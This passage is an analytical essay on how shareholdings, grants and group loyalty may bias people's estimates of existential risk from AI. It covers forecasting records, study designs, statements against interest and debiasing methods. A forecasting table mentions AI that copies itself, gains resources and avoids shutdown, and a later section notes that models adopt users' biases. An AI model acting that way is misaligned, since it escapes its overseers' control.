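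Later forecasts erred in both directions. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked more than 400 people around the start of 2025 how far AI would advance that year. Scores on standard tests were mostly close to the median forecasts or slightly below them, while the leading AI companies' revenue was nearly twice the forecast. *AI 2027* also erred in both directions, as described earlier.

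| Forecasters | Bias that critics suspect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022 | Complacency | AI progressed much faster than they expected |
| Domain experts in 2022 | Alarm | AI progressed faster than they expected |
| *AI 2027* authors, on 2025 | Alarm | AI progressed more slowly than they expected |
| *AI 2027* authors, on late 2026 | Alarm | AI progressed faster than they expected |

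The superforecasters' error and the first error in *AI 2027* both fit the biases their critics suspect. The other two errors are in the opposite direction from what those biases would produce. If fear had made the tournament's experts exaggerate AI, they should not have been surprised by how fast it advanced, but they were.

The four questions about AI are also much weaker evidence than they seem, because the rapid improvement of large language models probably decided all of them. A forecaster who missed that trend would get all four wrong, whether or not they had a stake. The disagreement about extinction is mostly about whether people can control very capable systems, which mathematics scores don't measure. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought extinction was. The superforecasters' underestimates give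 them reason to expect powerful AI sooner, and therefore to raise somewhat their estimates of catastrophe by an early date, but not to adopt the experts' 3%.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy whose precise monthly forecasts will provide a better record. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. If the organisers score each expert and publish the results by employer, they could show whether company staff predict too much progress and academics too little. They would still need separate questions about harm, such as the number of deaths in AI accidents by a given year.

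### What else could explain the gaps

If optimists are slightly more likely than other researchers to join companies, that can produce a gap almost as large as Pew's, even if nobody's views change after they take a job. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new researchers expect AI to be good for the country. If 25% of those optimists and 20% of the other 400 join companies, and the rest join universities, the companies will have 150 optimists among 230 staff (65%) and the universities will have 450 among 770 (58%). The gap is 7 points, compared with 8 in Pew's survey.

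Company researchers and academics could also estimate risk differently because they know different things. Company researchers work on newer systems, and academics more often study how systems fail, so each group may judge correctly from what it sees.

The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list took part, and fewer than 8% of those invited to the London survey did. If one researcher in ten is very worried about extinction, and these researchers are twice as likely as others to answer a survey about AI, they would make up 18% of the replies. Surveys could also understate worry, if worried staff at AI companies keep quiet because they fear a leak. A larger survey doesn't fix either problem, since 4,000 replies from an unrepresentative group are as misleading as 400.

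### A study that could measure the effect of a stake

The comparisons above consider only a person's employer. A better study would compare colleagues who own different numbers of shares for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

Hiring dates can provide such a comparison. Many young companies promise recruits shares worth a fixed sum at the latest share price. Suppose two engineers each receive a grant of $600,000. One joins in March, when a share is worth $20, and gets 30,000 shares. The other joins in May, after a funding round has raised the price to $60, and gets 10,000. If the price later reaches $120, the first holds $3.6 million and the second $1.2 million, though they do the same job and made similar choices. Researchers could compare the risk estimates of people hired in the two months before such a jump with those of people hired in the two months after. They would need to use the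 date each person accepted the offer, and to check that news of the funding round hadn't attracted a different kind of applicant.

Vesting dates would help test whether employees give lower estimates of AI risk because they fear upsetting their employer. Companies often give new staff no shares until they have worked for a year, then hand over a quarter of the grant at once. An employee dismissed in month 11 gets nothing, but one dismissed in month 13 keeps that quarter. Employees have similar reasons to hope for a high share price in both months, so if their estimates rise after month 12, fear of upsetting the employer is more likely than the value of the shares to have kept the earlier estimates low.

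The researchers would ask everyone for the probability of existential catastrophe by 2050, and separately how much risk they would accept, since wealth might legitimately change the second answer. They should also ask about an unrelated danger, such as nuclear war. If larger shareholders gave lower estimates for that too, wealth might only have made them more optimistic in general. An independent body would have to match the answers to shareholding records and then delete the names, since few employees would speak freely to their own company. It should also follow people who resign, because the richest and the most worried may be the first to leave.

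The number of participants needed depends on how much estimates vary. Statisticians usually measure this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because a stake that doubles everyone's odds then adds the same amount, 0.69, to each person's estimate. Suppose the standard deviation is 2. If the middle estimate is 5%, about two-thirds of people would then give answers between 0.7% and 28%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for significance, a common rule is

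people per group = 16 × variance ÷ (difference)²

For a doubling of the odds, this gives 16 × 4 ÷ 0.48, or about 133 people per group. Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. The last column shows how much an earlier estimate from each person would help, if it was made before they knew what their shares would be worth and had a correlation of 0.8 with the later one.

| Change in the odds | People per group, one survey | People per group, with an earlier estimate |
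|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 133 | 48 |
| 1.5 times | 389 | 140 |
| 1.2 times | 1,925 | 693 |

The bottom row may be the realistic one, because the factor of 1.5 to 2 is for having a paid position at all, and tripling the value of shares held by someone who already has one might have a much smaller effect. If a study with 133 people per group found no difference, the true effect could still be a factor of 1.6 in either direction. Even a company with 5,000 staff would hire too few people around any one price jump to detect a small effect, so researchers would need several companies or several jumps, and earlier estimates from as many people as possible.

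Researchers should test the effect of pessimists' stakes in the same way. When a foundation scores applications for AI safety grants and funds only those above a cut-off, the applicants just above it and just below it form two similar groups. If depending on alarmed donors raises risk estimates, the successful applicants should give higher estimates a year later than the unsuccessful ones. The researchers would have to trace unsuccessful applicants who had left the field. They would also have to pool several years of grants, since a single round is unlikely to have 133 applicants just below the cut-off.

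## Weighing an estimate from someone with a stake

Suppose a shareholder in an AI company says there is a 5% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2050, and a campaigner says 60%. Their stakes are a reason to rely less on their judgment, but don't make their arguments any better or worse.

If the shareholder argues that people could always shut down a dangerous system because it runs in a few known data centres, a listener can ask whether copies could run elsewhere, and her shares have no bearing on the answer. Her shares matter when the listener has to trust her, as when she says that after ten years in the industry an estimate of 5% feels about right, or when she cites internal tests that outsiders can't see.

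Listeners can examine much of the public argument about AI on its merits. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, the two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts or values. For example, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, agree about what AI can do today and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argued that everyone's personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does. Researchers can test whether such defences keep up with attacks,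 regardless of who employed LeCun.

About three-quarters of the conclusions that Koçak and her colleagues studied depended on at least one unstated premise, so it helps to write down any that are missing. For example, the claim that "no company would release a system that could kill its customers" depends on the premise that the company would know the system was that dangerous.

A listener who checks all of a speaker's arguments has still checked only the ones the speaker chose to give. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a sensible juror expects a lawyer to pick experts who favour her side, and may discount their testimony without thinking any of them is biased. Likewise, the shareholder's arguments could all be sound and still leave out the best arguments against her position.

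### Explaining a belief away

The philosopher Ballantyne uses the term "debunking" for dismissing what someone says by attributing a bias to them. He treats bias as a tendency to err, so a biased person can still be right in a particular case. He asks what would justify an accusation of bias and finds that the usual justifications are weaker than they feel.

People often assume they are right and conclude that only bias can explain why a clever, well-informed opponent disagrees. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss every opponent, including those who know more. An accusation of bias is better justified when the opponent has seen conclusive evidence and still rejects it, like a member of the Flat Earth Society who has looked at photographs from space. But nobody has conclusive evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

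Some people look into their own motives, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the bias must be on the other side. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs her reasoning but leaves it feeling normal, so she needs an instrument to detect the problem and can't rely on checking her sums again.

The most useful reason for discounting someone's estimate is a specific cause of bias. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you attend a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of who played better. In an argument about AI, a shareholding or a campaigner's dependence on alarmed donors can give you the same kind of reason.

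Ballantyne adds that you must have looked for anything that offsets the bias. If Aksel's father judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students, he may deserve more trust. People rarely look for such offsets in those who disagree with them. In AI, a good forecasting record would count, as would dated evidence that someone held the same opinion before taking the job. Professional experience alone counts for less, since the auditors described earlier favoured their imagined clients however long they had worked.

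Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton (not the Thomas Kelly who studied failed prophecies), gives a reason why accusations of bias so often lead nowhere. His 2022 book *Bias* defines the objectionable kind of bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. People's views on a topic therefore limit whom they can regard as biased about it. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% will see a profession that keeps saying 5% as far too complacent, while someone who thinks it is 0.1% will see the same profession as alarmist. Each accusation follows from what the accuser already believed, so it gives the other person no new reason to change their mind. Christensen's answer is to allow only reasons that don't depend on the disputed belief. That rule seems too strict for disputes about the shape of the Earth, but it suits disputes about AI risk, which neither side can claim to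 have settled.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), considers most arguments from bias unproductive because everyone is biased all the time. He points out that a critic could dismiss any conservative argument he makes as the self-interest of a well-off straight white man. Accusations of motivated reasoning about AI are just as easy to make and to reverse. One person can say that safety researchers exaggerate because fear brings in grants, and another can reply that developers play down the danger because fear brings in regulation. Both accusations would work equally well for nuclear war or climate change. An accusation becomes useful when it specifies a particular stake and the direction and size of its effect on the estimate, because other people can then check it.

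Ballantyne concludes that because people can't dismiss their opponents as often as they would like, they should hold their controversial beliefs with less confidence. He doesn't say how much less, and a reader needs a number to work that out.

### Correcting both estimates

The reader first records what each person stands to gain or lose, including friends and reputation as well as money, and checks that both estimates refer to the same outcome and date. The reader then chooses a plausible change in odds for each stake, ideally before calculating its effect on the answer. After applying these changes to both estimates, the reader reports a range.

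The shareholder's estimate of 5% equals odds of 0.053. If her stake has halved her odds, they would be 0.105 without it, or 9.5%. The campaigner's estimate of 60% equals odds of 1.5. If his stake has doubled his odds, they would be 0.75 without it, or 43%. The table shows the results for other sizes of effect.

| Change in odds from each stake | Shareholder | Campaigner | Campaigner's odds divided by shareholder's |
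|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% | 28.5 |
| 1.5 times | 7% | 50% | 12.7 |
| 2 times | 9.5% | 43% | 7.1 |
| 4 times | 17% | 27% | 1.8 |
| 5.3 times | 22% | 22% | 1.0 |

To explain the whole disagreement, the two people's stakes would need to have shifted the odds 28.5-fold in total, or about 5.3-fold each. That is more than the fourfold shift we set as a generous upper limit for a paid position, so the two would probably still disagree, though by less, if neither had anything to gain.

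The factor of two is an illustration. It is at the top of the range that the experiments on pay suggested, but none of them measured shareholders or campaigners, and a particular person's stake may have had no effect. A fair report would therefore put the shareholder at 5% to 10% and the campaigner at 43% to 60%. These ranges are guesses at what each would have said without the stake, and both people could still be badly wrong about AI.

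Sometimes the direction of the bias is also unclear. The shareholder might gain if investors believed her company's systems were powerful enough to be dangerous, and the campaigner's dread might have made him underestimate the risk. Allowing for a factor of two in the odds either way gives 2.6% to 9.5% for her and 43% to 75% for him. Their stakes then make both estimates less certain without suggesting that either should be higher or lower.

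### Speaking against one's own interest

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that damaged the speaker's own interests, if the speaker is unavailable to testify, because a sensible person wouldn't say something so damaging without believing it. A warning from someone who loses money by giving it deserves extra weight for the same reason. The correction for bias also changes. If the shareholder had said 20%, against her financial interest, doubling the odds would raise her estimate to 33%.

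Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to promise not to criticise OpenAI is the best-known case in AI of someone risking their own money to speak freely. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as humans. He believed that refusing would cost him his shares. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said the company had never enforced the clause allowing it to cancel equity. Kokotajlo was therefore not certain to lose most of his family's wealth, but he was ready to, and that readiness is what matters for judging his sincerity.

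He still had other stakes. People in the safety movement soon proposed rewarding him with money or recognition, and he has since built a career on forecasts of rapid AI progress. He was also still bound by a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders couldn't check everything he had seen.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. That answers the suspicion that warnings from AI companies are advertising. But he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which is Anthropic's main rival and could gain from an attack on Anthropic alone. His statement went against that interest too, because he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His post announcing the resignation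 drew more than 115 million views, so he now has a public reputation that depends on the danger being real.

Coxon's first-hand claims were narrower than the headlines. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he feared it would do so under pressure. His account of what happened inside the company deserves more weight than his forecast, because seeing a company's work from the inside gives only limited evidence about whether humanity will survive that work.

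Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with Coxon the next day and kept his job. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. A company preparing to sell shares is unlikely to want those statements in the news. They were less clearly against Hubinger's own interest, because his field becomes more important if the problem is unsolved, and many of his colleagues and friends share his concern.

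People who resign are also an unrepresentative group, so a resignation is poor evidence of what insiders believe on average, even though it is good evidence of what that one person believes. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees whose median estimate is 5%, and their estimates vary as widely as in the earlier sample-size calculation. About 50 of them would put the risk above 85%. Several of those could resign in alarm, each making a real personal sacrifice, while the typical employee remained fairly calm.

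Optimists can speak against their interest too. If a safety researcher tells her donors that the danger is much smaller than she thought, and loses her grant as a result, her estimate deserves the same extra weight as Coxon's. Such people may get less attention, since a newspaper is more likely to report a warning that everyone could die than a researcher changing fields.

### A survey of Soares's own audience

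Studies by authors with a stake need a different kind of check, because a stake can influence whom researchers ask, what they ask and how they describe the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

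The median rose from 50% to 70%. It would make no sense to halve the odds of that 70% because Soares has a stake, since the audience gave the answers. The useful checks concern the design:

- **Who answered.** About 180 people chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median was already 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023.
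- **What they answered.** The question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which the researchers' version did not. That probably raised the estimates, and it makes them a poor guide to what people expect if governments intervene.
- **How large the change was.** People chose from seven ranges, so the median moved by a single step, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all.
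- **What the comparison was.** Nobody heard a different speaker. A good talk by a sceptic might have moved the same audience the other way.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. Kestin and Soares report odds of 512 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift among people who had heard only a little about the subject before. That figure comes from nine people who raised their estimates and none who lowered them, like a coin landing heads nine times in a row. This is decent evidence that the event persuaded newcomers, but it isn't evidence that they were right to be persuaded.

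Kestin and Soares admit most of these problems, including that people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after the talk. They also reported that, of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts found the case weak, but an author who wanted only good publicity for the book could have left this result out.

Before the event, people who knew a lot about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of people who knew little, which is some evidence against the claim that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. The audience was unusual, so this doesn't settle the matter. But Soares has an interest in believing that more exposure to the arguments produces more concern, and his own data only partly supported that belief.

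### Mistakes in discounting

Most people correct only the estimates they dislike. One way to find a middle value between a shareholder's estimate of 5% and a campaigner's of 60% is to multiply their odds and take the square root, which gives 22%. Doubling the shareholder's odds and halving the campaigner's to correct for bias leaves the result at 22%. A reader who corrects only the shareholder's estimate gets 28%, and one who corrects only the campaigner's gets 17%. Each reader can present this as an adjustment for bias, but both have moved the answer towards the side they preferred.

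It is also easy to count one stake twice, because the earlier ranges for wishing, a paid position and group membership overlap. The shareholder wants her company to succeed, works there, and has colleagues who think the same way. Multiplying the tops of the three ranges (1.6, 2 and 1.7) gives a factor of 5.4, but much of that is the same bias counted again. Applying the full factor would raise her 5% to 22% and lower the campaigner's 60% to 22%, so their whole disagreement would appear to be due to bias.

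Double counting can also happen when someone has already corrected her own estimate for her stake, as a few forecasters say they do, or when a reader has already rejected her arguments on their merits. If the reader gives her estimate no weight because the reasoning behind it failed, her shares can't be a reason to discount it further.

People have trouble noticing when they exempt themselves from a bias they see in others. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people rate themselves as less prone to various biases than others, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. In one of their studies, students rated their own qualities and then read that people usually rate themselves too highly. Most still said their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

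Ballantyne attributes the blind spot to three causes. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, which usually doesn't reveal bias. They assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that an informed person who disagrees must be biased. They also like to think well of themselves. In one set of experiments he describes, observers saw more bias in other people even after reading or hearing detailed accounts of what those people had been thinking. Some of the measured effect may come from how people interpret the survey questions, but the effect appears in many studies.

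Intelligence does not protect people from the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that students with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. Students who admitted to being biased were no better at avoiding the biases. An engineer or safety researcher who has read the research on motivated reasoning may therefore become better at finding it in other people's estimates without changing her own.

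## Correcting one's own estimate and a group's

People who learn about a bias usually still show it, but a few practices have reduced bias in experiments. Most of the tests involved lawsuits, social issues or world politics, and few participants had much to gain or lose. Using these practices on an estimate of AI risk therefore means extrapolating, though some results are strong enough to make the effort worthwhile.

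### Arguing against oneself

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, gave people with firm views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. With no special instructions, people thought the study they agreed with was better research, and they became more convinced of their own view. Asking people to weigh the evidence impartially made no difference. The bias disappeared in another group, who were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

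People told to "be objective" probably think they already are. Asking whether they would judge a study the same way if its results were reversed gives them something specific to do. For example, an engineer who reads that a model behaved well in a safety test can ask whether she would have called the test artificial if the model had misbehaved.

Babcock and colleagues tried a similar exercise in their mock lawsuit. In 23 of the 49 pairs, students read a short note saying that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. 4% of the pairs who did the exercise failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and they spent half as much on legal fees. On the rough conversion used earlier, the effect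 of being on one side fell from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.1. With so few pairs, the true remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to about $17,000.

The list probably mattered more than the note. In an earlier experiment, telling students about the bias changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. They expected the bias to affect the other side but not themselves.

Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested the exercise on 468 students at 12 American law schools. Listing weaknesses reduced bias in the students' predictions of what a judge would award, but not in their views of a fair settlement. Students who strongly disliked ambiguity tended to be more biased, and the exercise improved their predictions too. Fairness and acceptable risk both depend partly on values, so the exercise may do more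 to correct people's estimates of the probability of disaster than their views of how much risk is acceptable.

Real stakes may also weaken the effect. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study in which a similar exercise did not help practising lawyers who were predicting the results of their own cases. The researchers suggested that people resist the exercise more when they have more invested in the outcome. In this respect, an engineer with $9 million in shares is more like those lawyers than the students.

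Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring, the pull of a number that a person has just heard. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested price swayed car experts less after they listed reasons it was wrong. Someone who hears a colleague put the risk from AI at 30% could list reasons that figure might be wrong before choosing her own. The list should be short. In a 2002 experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have ended differently became more certain that its outcome had been predictable, apparently because they struggled to reach ten.

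### Warnings, payment and training

Warnings and appeals to fairness have mostly failed to reduce bias, and so have payments for accuracy. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which people playing a prosecutor or a defence lawyer favoured their own side even though they could earn €100 by predicting the court's ruling accurately. Bigger bonuses also had little effect in the experiments on wheat prices and electric shocks. Payment did shrink the political bias that Khanna and Sood measured, perhaps because it reduces insincere answers more than bias.

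Carey Morewedge and colleagues had more success in 2015 with a computer game in which players search for a missing neighbour, make typical errors of judgment, and get feedback on them. Playing once reduced several biases by more than 30% immediately and by almost a quarter at least two months later, more than a training video did.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge later tested this kind of training outside the laboratory. They gave it to 290 graduate students, some before and some after the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The case did not mention bias. Students who had already trained were less likely to choose the worse option, which seemed right only if they looked solely for evidence supporting it. The course timetable decided who trained first, which is close to random assignment. But the students had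 no stake in the launch, so the training may have made them more careful without making them better at setting aside what they wanted to be true.

### Forecasting in teams

The largest test of ways to improve forecasts is the Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described in 2014. It competed in a two-year tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics. The research arm of the American intelligence agencies sponsored the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about an hour and taught people, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened. It improved accuracy by about 10%. Teams did better than people working alone, and the top 2% of forecasters did better still when the researchers put them in teams together.

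Sharing estimates doesn't always help. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, students who saw one another's answers to factual questions gave more similar answers without becoming more accurate as a group. The tournament teams knew that the organisers would score their forecasts, which gave them a reason to challenge a teammate's estimate. A group that wants to estimate AI risk should collect each member's estimate privately before discussing it, and should score any estimates that can be checked against outcomes.

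The project shows that ordinary people can learn to forecast better. But most of its forecasters had no stake in the events, so it can't show how much of a shareholder's or campaigner's bias the same methods would remove.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Adversarial collaboration deals more directly with entrenched disagreement by making opponents work together. It is easiest when they can agree on an experiment. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), for example, tested rival theories about political ideology and resistance to evidence on 6,181 people in the United States. Even then, participants seldom change sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried the method reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

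The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mainly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

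The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and wrote out the reasons for their forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on a handful.

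Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The discussions may have caused little of this narrowing. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to react to the newly released GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates on reflection and four lowered them.

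Each group could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to those the other group used, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The table shows how some of the possible cruxes would have changed the median participant's estimate, which started at 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: new estimate | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: new estimate |
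|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

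The first question would do the most to bring the two groups together, mainly if the answer were no. The median concerned participant's estimate would then drop to about 23%, because years would have passed without the abilities they feared. Knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points. The last row helps to explain why rapid progress in AI has not settled the argument. Most sceptics already expected AI to become very capable this century, but doubted that it would kill everyone.

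### Whether bias explains the gap

Stakes could explain a 208-fold gap only if they had shifted each group's odds about 14-fold in opposite directions. If they had shifted each by a factor of four, a generous upper limit for the effect of a paid position, correcting both would still leave the concerned group at about 6% and the sceptics at 0.5%. The sceptics had no obvious financial reason to give a low number, since the institute paid them by the hour whatever they concluded. However, superforecasters have a reputation to protect.

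The gap is weak evidence of how far experts in general disagree, because the organisers chose participants for their disagreement. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved the experts who shared that concern.

Much of the gap also depended on the exact question:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
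| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The "very bad outcomes" were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in people's ratings of their own lives. In the top row, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years, which excluded futures where most people survive but permanently lose control. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to this focus because he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

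In the last row, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 at 12%, compared with 3% for the concerned group. This counts against the idea that the sceptics simply couldn't face bad news, but a wish to place the danger beyond one's own lifetime would produce the same pattern.

The two groups also reasoned differently, as Carlsmith and Soares do. According to one participant, sceptics list the steps to disaster, while concerned people list the conditions for survival. These habits could come from professional training, temperament or friends. The institute also noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines.

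People in each group said they would learn more from whether people like themselves changed their minds than from any other question resolving by 2030. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate at all if leading safety researchers halved theirs. Group loyalty could explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Their study couldn't separate the two explanations. The study also didn't measure anyone's personal stakes. Bias may well account for part of the gap between the groups, but a bias as small as those in the experiments would leave most of it unexplained.

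### Language models as a second opinion

A language model has no shares or friendships at stake, so it might seem to be an impartial judge of AI risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' median had been 5%, with nine-tenths of their answers between 0% and 70%.

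The models' agreement is weak evidence because they were trained on much of the same human writing, probably including the published surveys. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of their explanations. Asking 241 of these models is more like asking one well-read person 241 times than asking 241 experts. Kauk also thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

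The companies that train the models also have stakes, which could favor higher or lower estimates, and they influence what their models say about controversial subjects. Kauk's data don't show that any company has slanted its models' estimates. Models that anyone can download gave much the same estimates as the others, and the odds given by Chinese models were only about 1.25 times those given by American ones. But these comparisons wouldn't reveal a slant that all the companies shared.

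Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Since price is a rough guide to ability, this could mean that better reasoning leads to more worry, or that larger models have absorbed more of what worried people write. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

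Models can also take on a user's bias. Saloni Dash and colleagues reported in 2026 that models told to play someone with a political identity judged scientific evidence about gun control much more accurately when the right answer suited that identity. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed. An engineer who mentions her employer before asking about AI risk may therefore get an answer that suits someone in her job.

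Clear instructions about method can reduce a model's bias. In one of Yang's medical tasks, a model analyzing identical data found in 100% of runs that alcohol caused cancer, but in only 12% that vaccination did. When the instructions specified what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the vaccination figure rose to 46%. Another of the four models mostly applied the same rule whatever the exposure was called.

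A language model is more useful for generating objections to an estimate than for judging it. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can ask the model for the three best objections to 5% and, in a separate conversation, the three best objections to 60%, without revealing which number is her own. She can then check the arguments herself.

### A procedure for revising an estimate

These findings suggest five steps. Nobody has tested them together, and the third is an untested extension of the question Lord and colleagues used.

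1. **Write down the estimate and the stakes.** Include the outcome, the date by which it would happen and, separately, the highest risk you would accept. List your own stakes as fully as you would list an opponent's. Date the page and don't edit it later.
2. **Argue the other side.** Write the two or three best reasons why your estimate is wrong. Show them to someone who disagrees with you, and ask whether they would make the case that way.
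3. **Imagine the stake reversed.** An engineer could suppose that she would make a fortune if her company's shares fell, and a campaigner that his donors would pay him only if the danger were small. Each then rereads the evidence that influenced them most and asks whether it still seems as strong.
4. **Make forecasts that resolve within two years.** Say in advance how each result would change the main estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions within that range.
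5. **Score the forecasts.** Keep the misses on the same page as the successes.

In the fourth step, simple arithmetic can catch one kind of wishful thinking. Today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(disaster) = P(event) × P(disaster if event) + P(no event) × P(disaster if no event)

Suppose a campaigner puts the risk at 60% and thinks there is a 25% chance that an alarming event will happen by 2028. If the event would raise his estimate to 75%, then its not happening by 2028 must lower his estimate to 55%, because 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 55% = 60%. If he says he would stay at 60% when nothing happens, he is counting only the bad news. An engineer who would lower her estimate after a clean safety test but not raise it after a failed one makes the same mistake in reverse.

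People aren't very good at predicting how they will change their minds. After spending about ten minutes considering what they would think if AI killed people in two increasingly deadly events, concerned participants in the institute's project gave a median risk of 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, they gave a median of 17%. The rule written in advance is therefore a starting point, and anyone who departs from it should write down why.

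The fifth step can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the engineer gives a 20% chance that a government will order a company to withdraw an AI model by the end of 2028. If it happens, her score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it doesn't, her score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.
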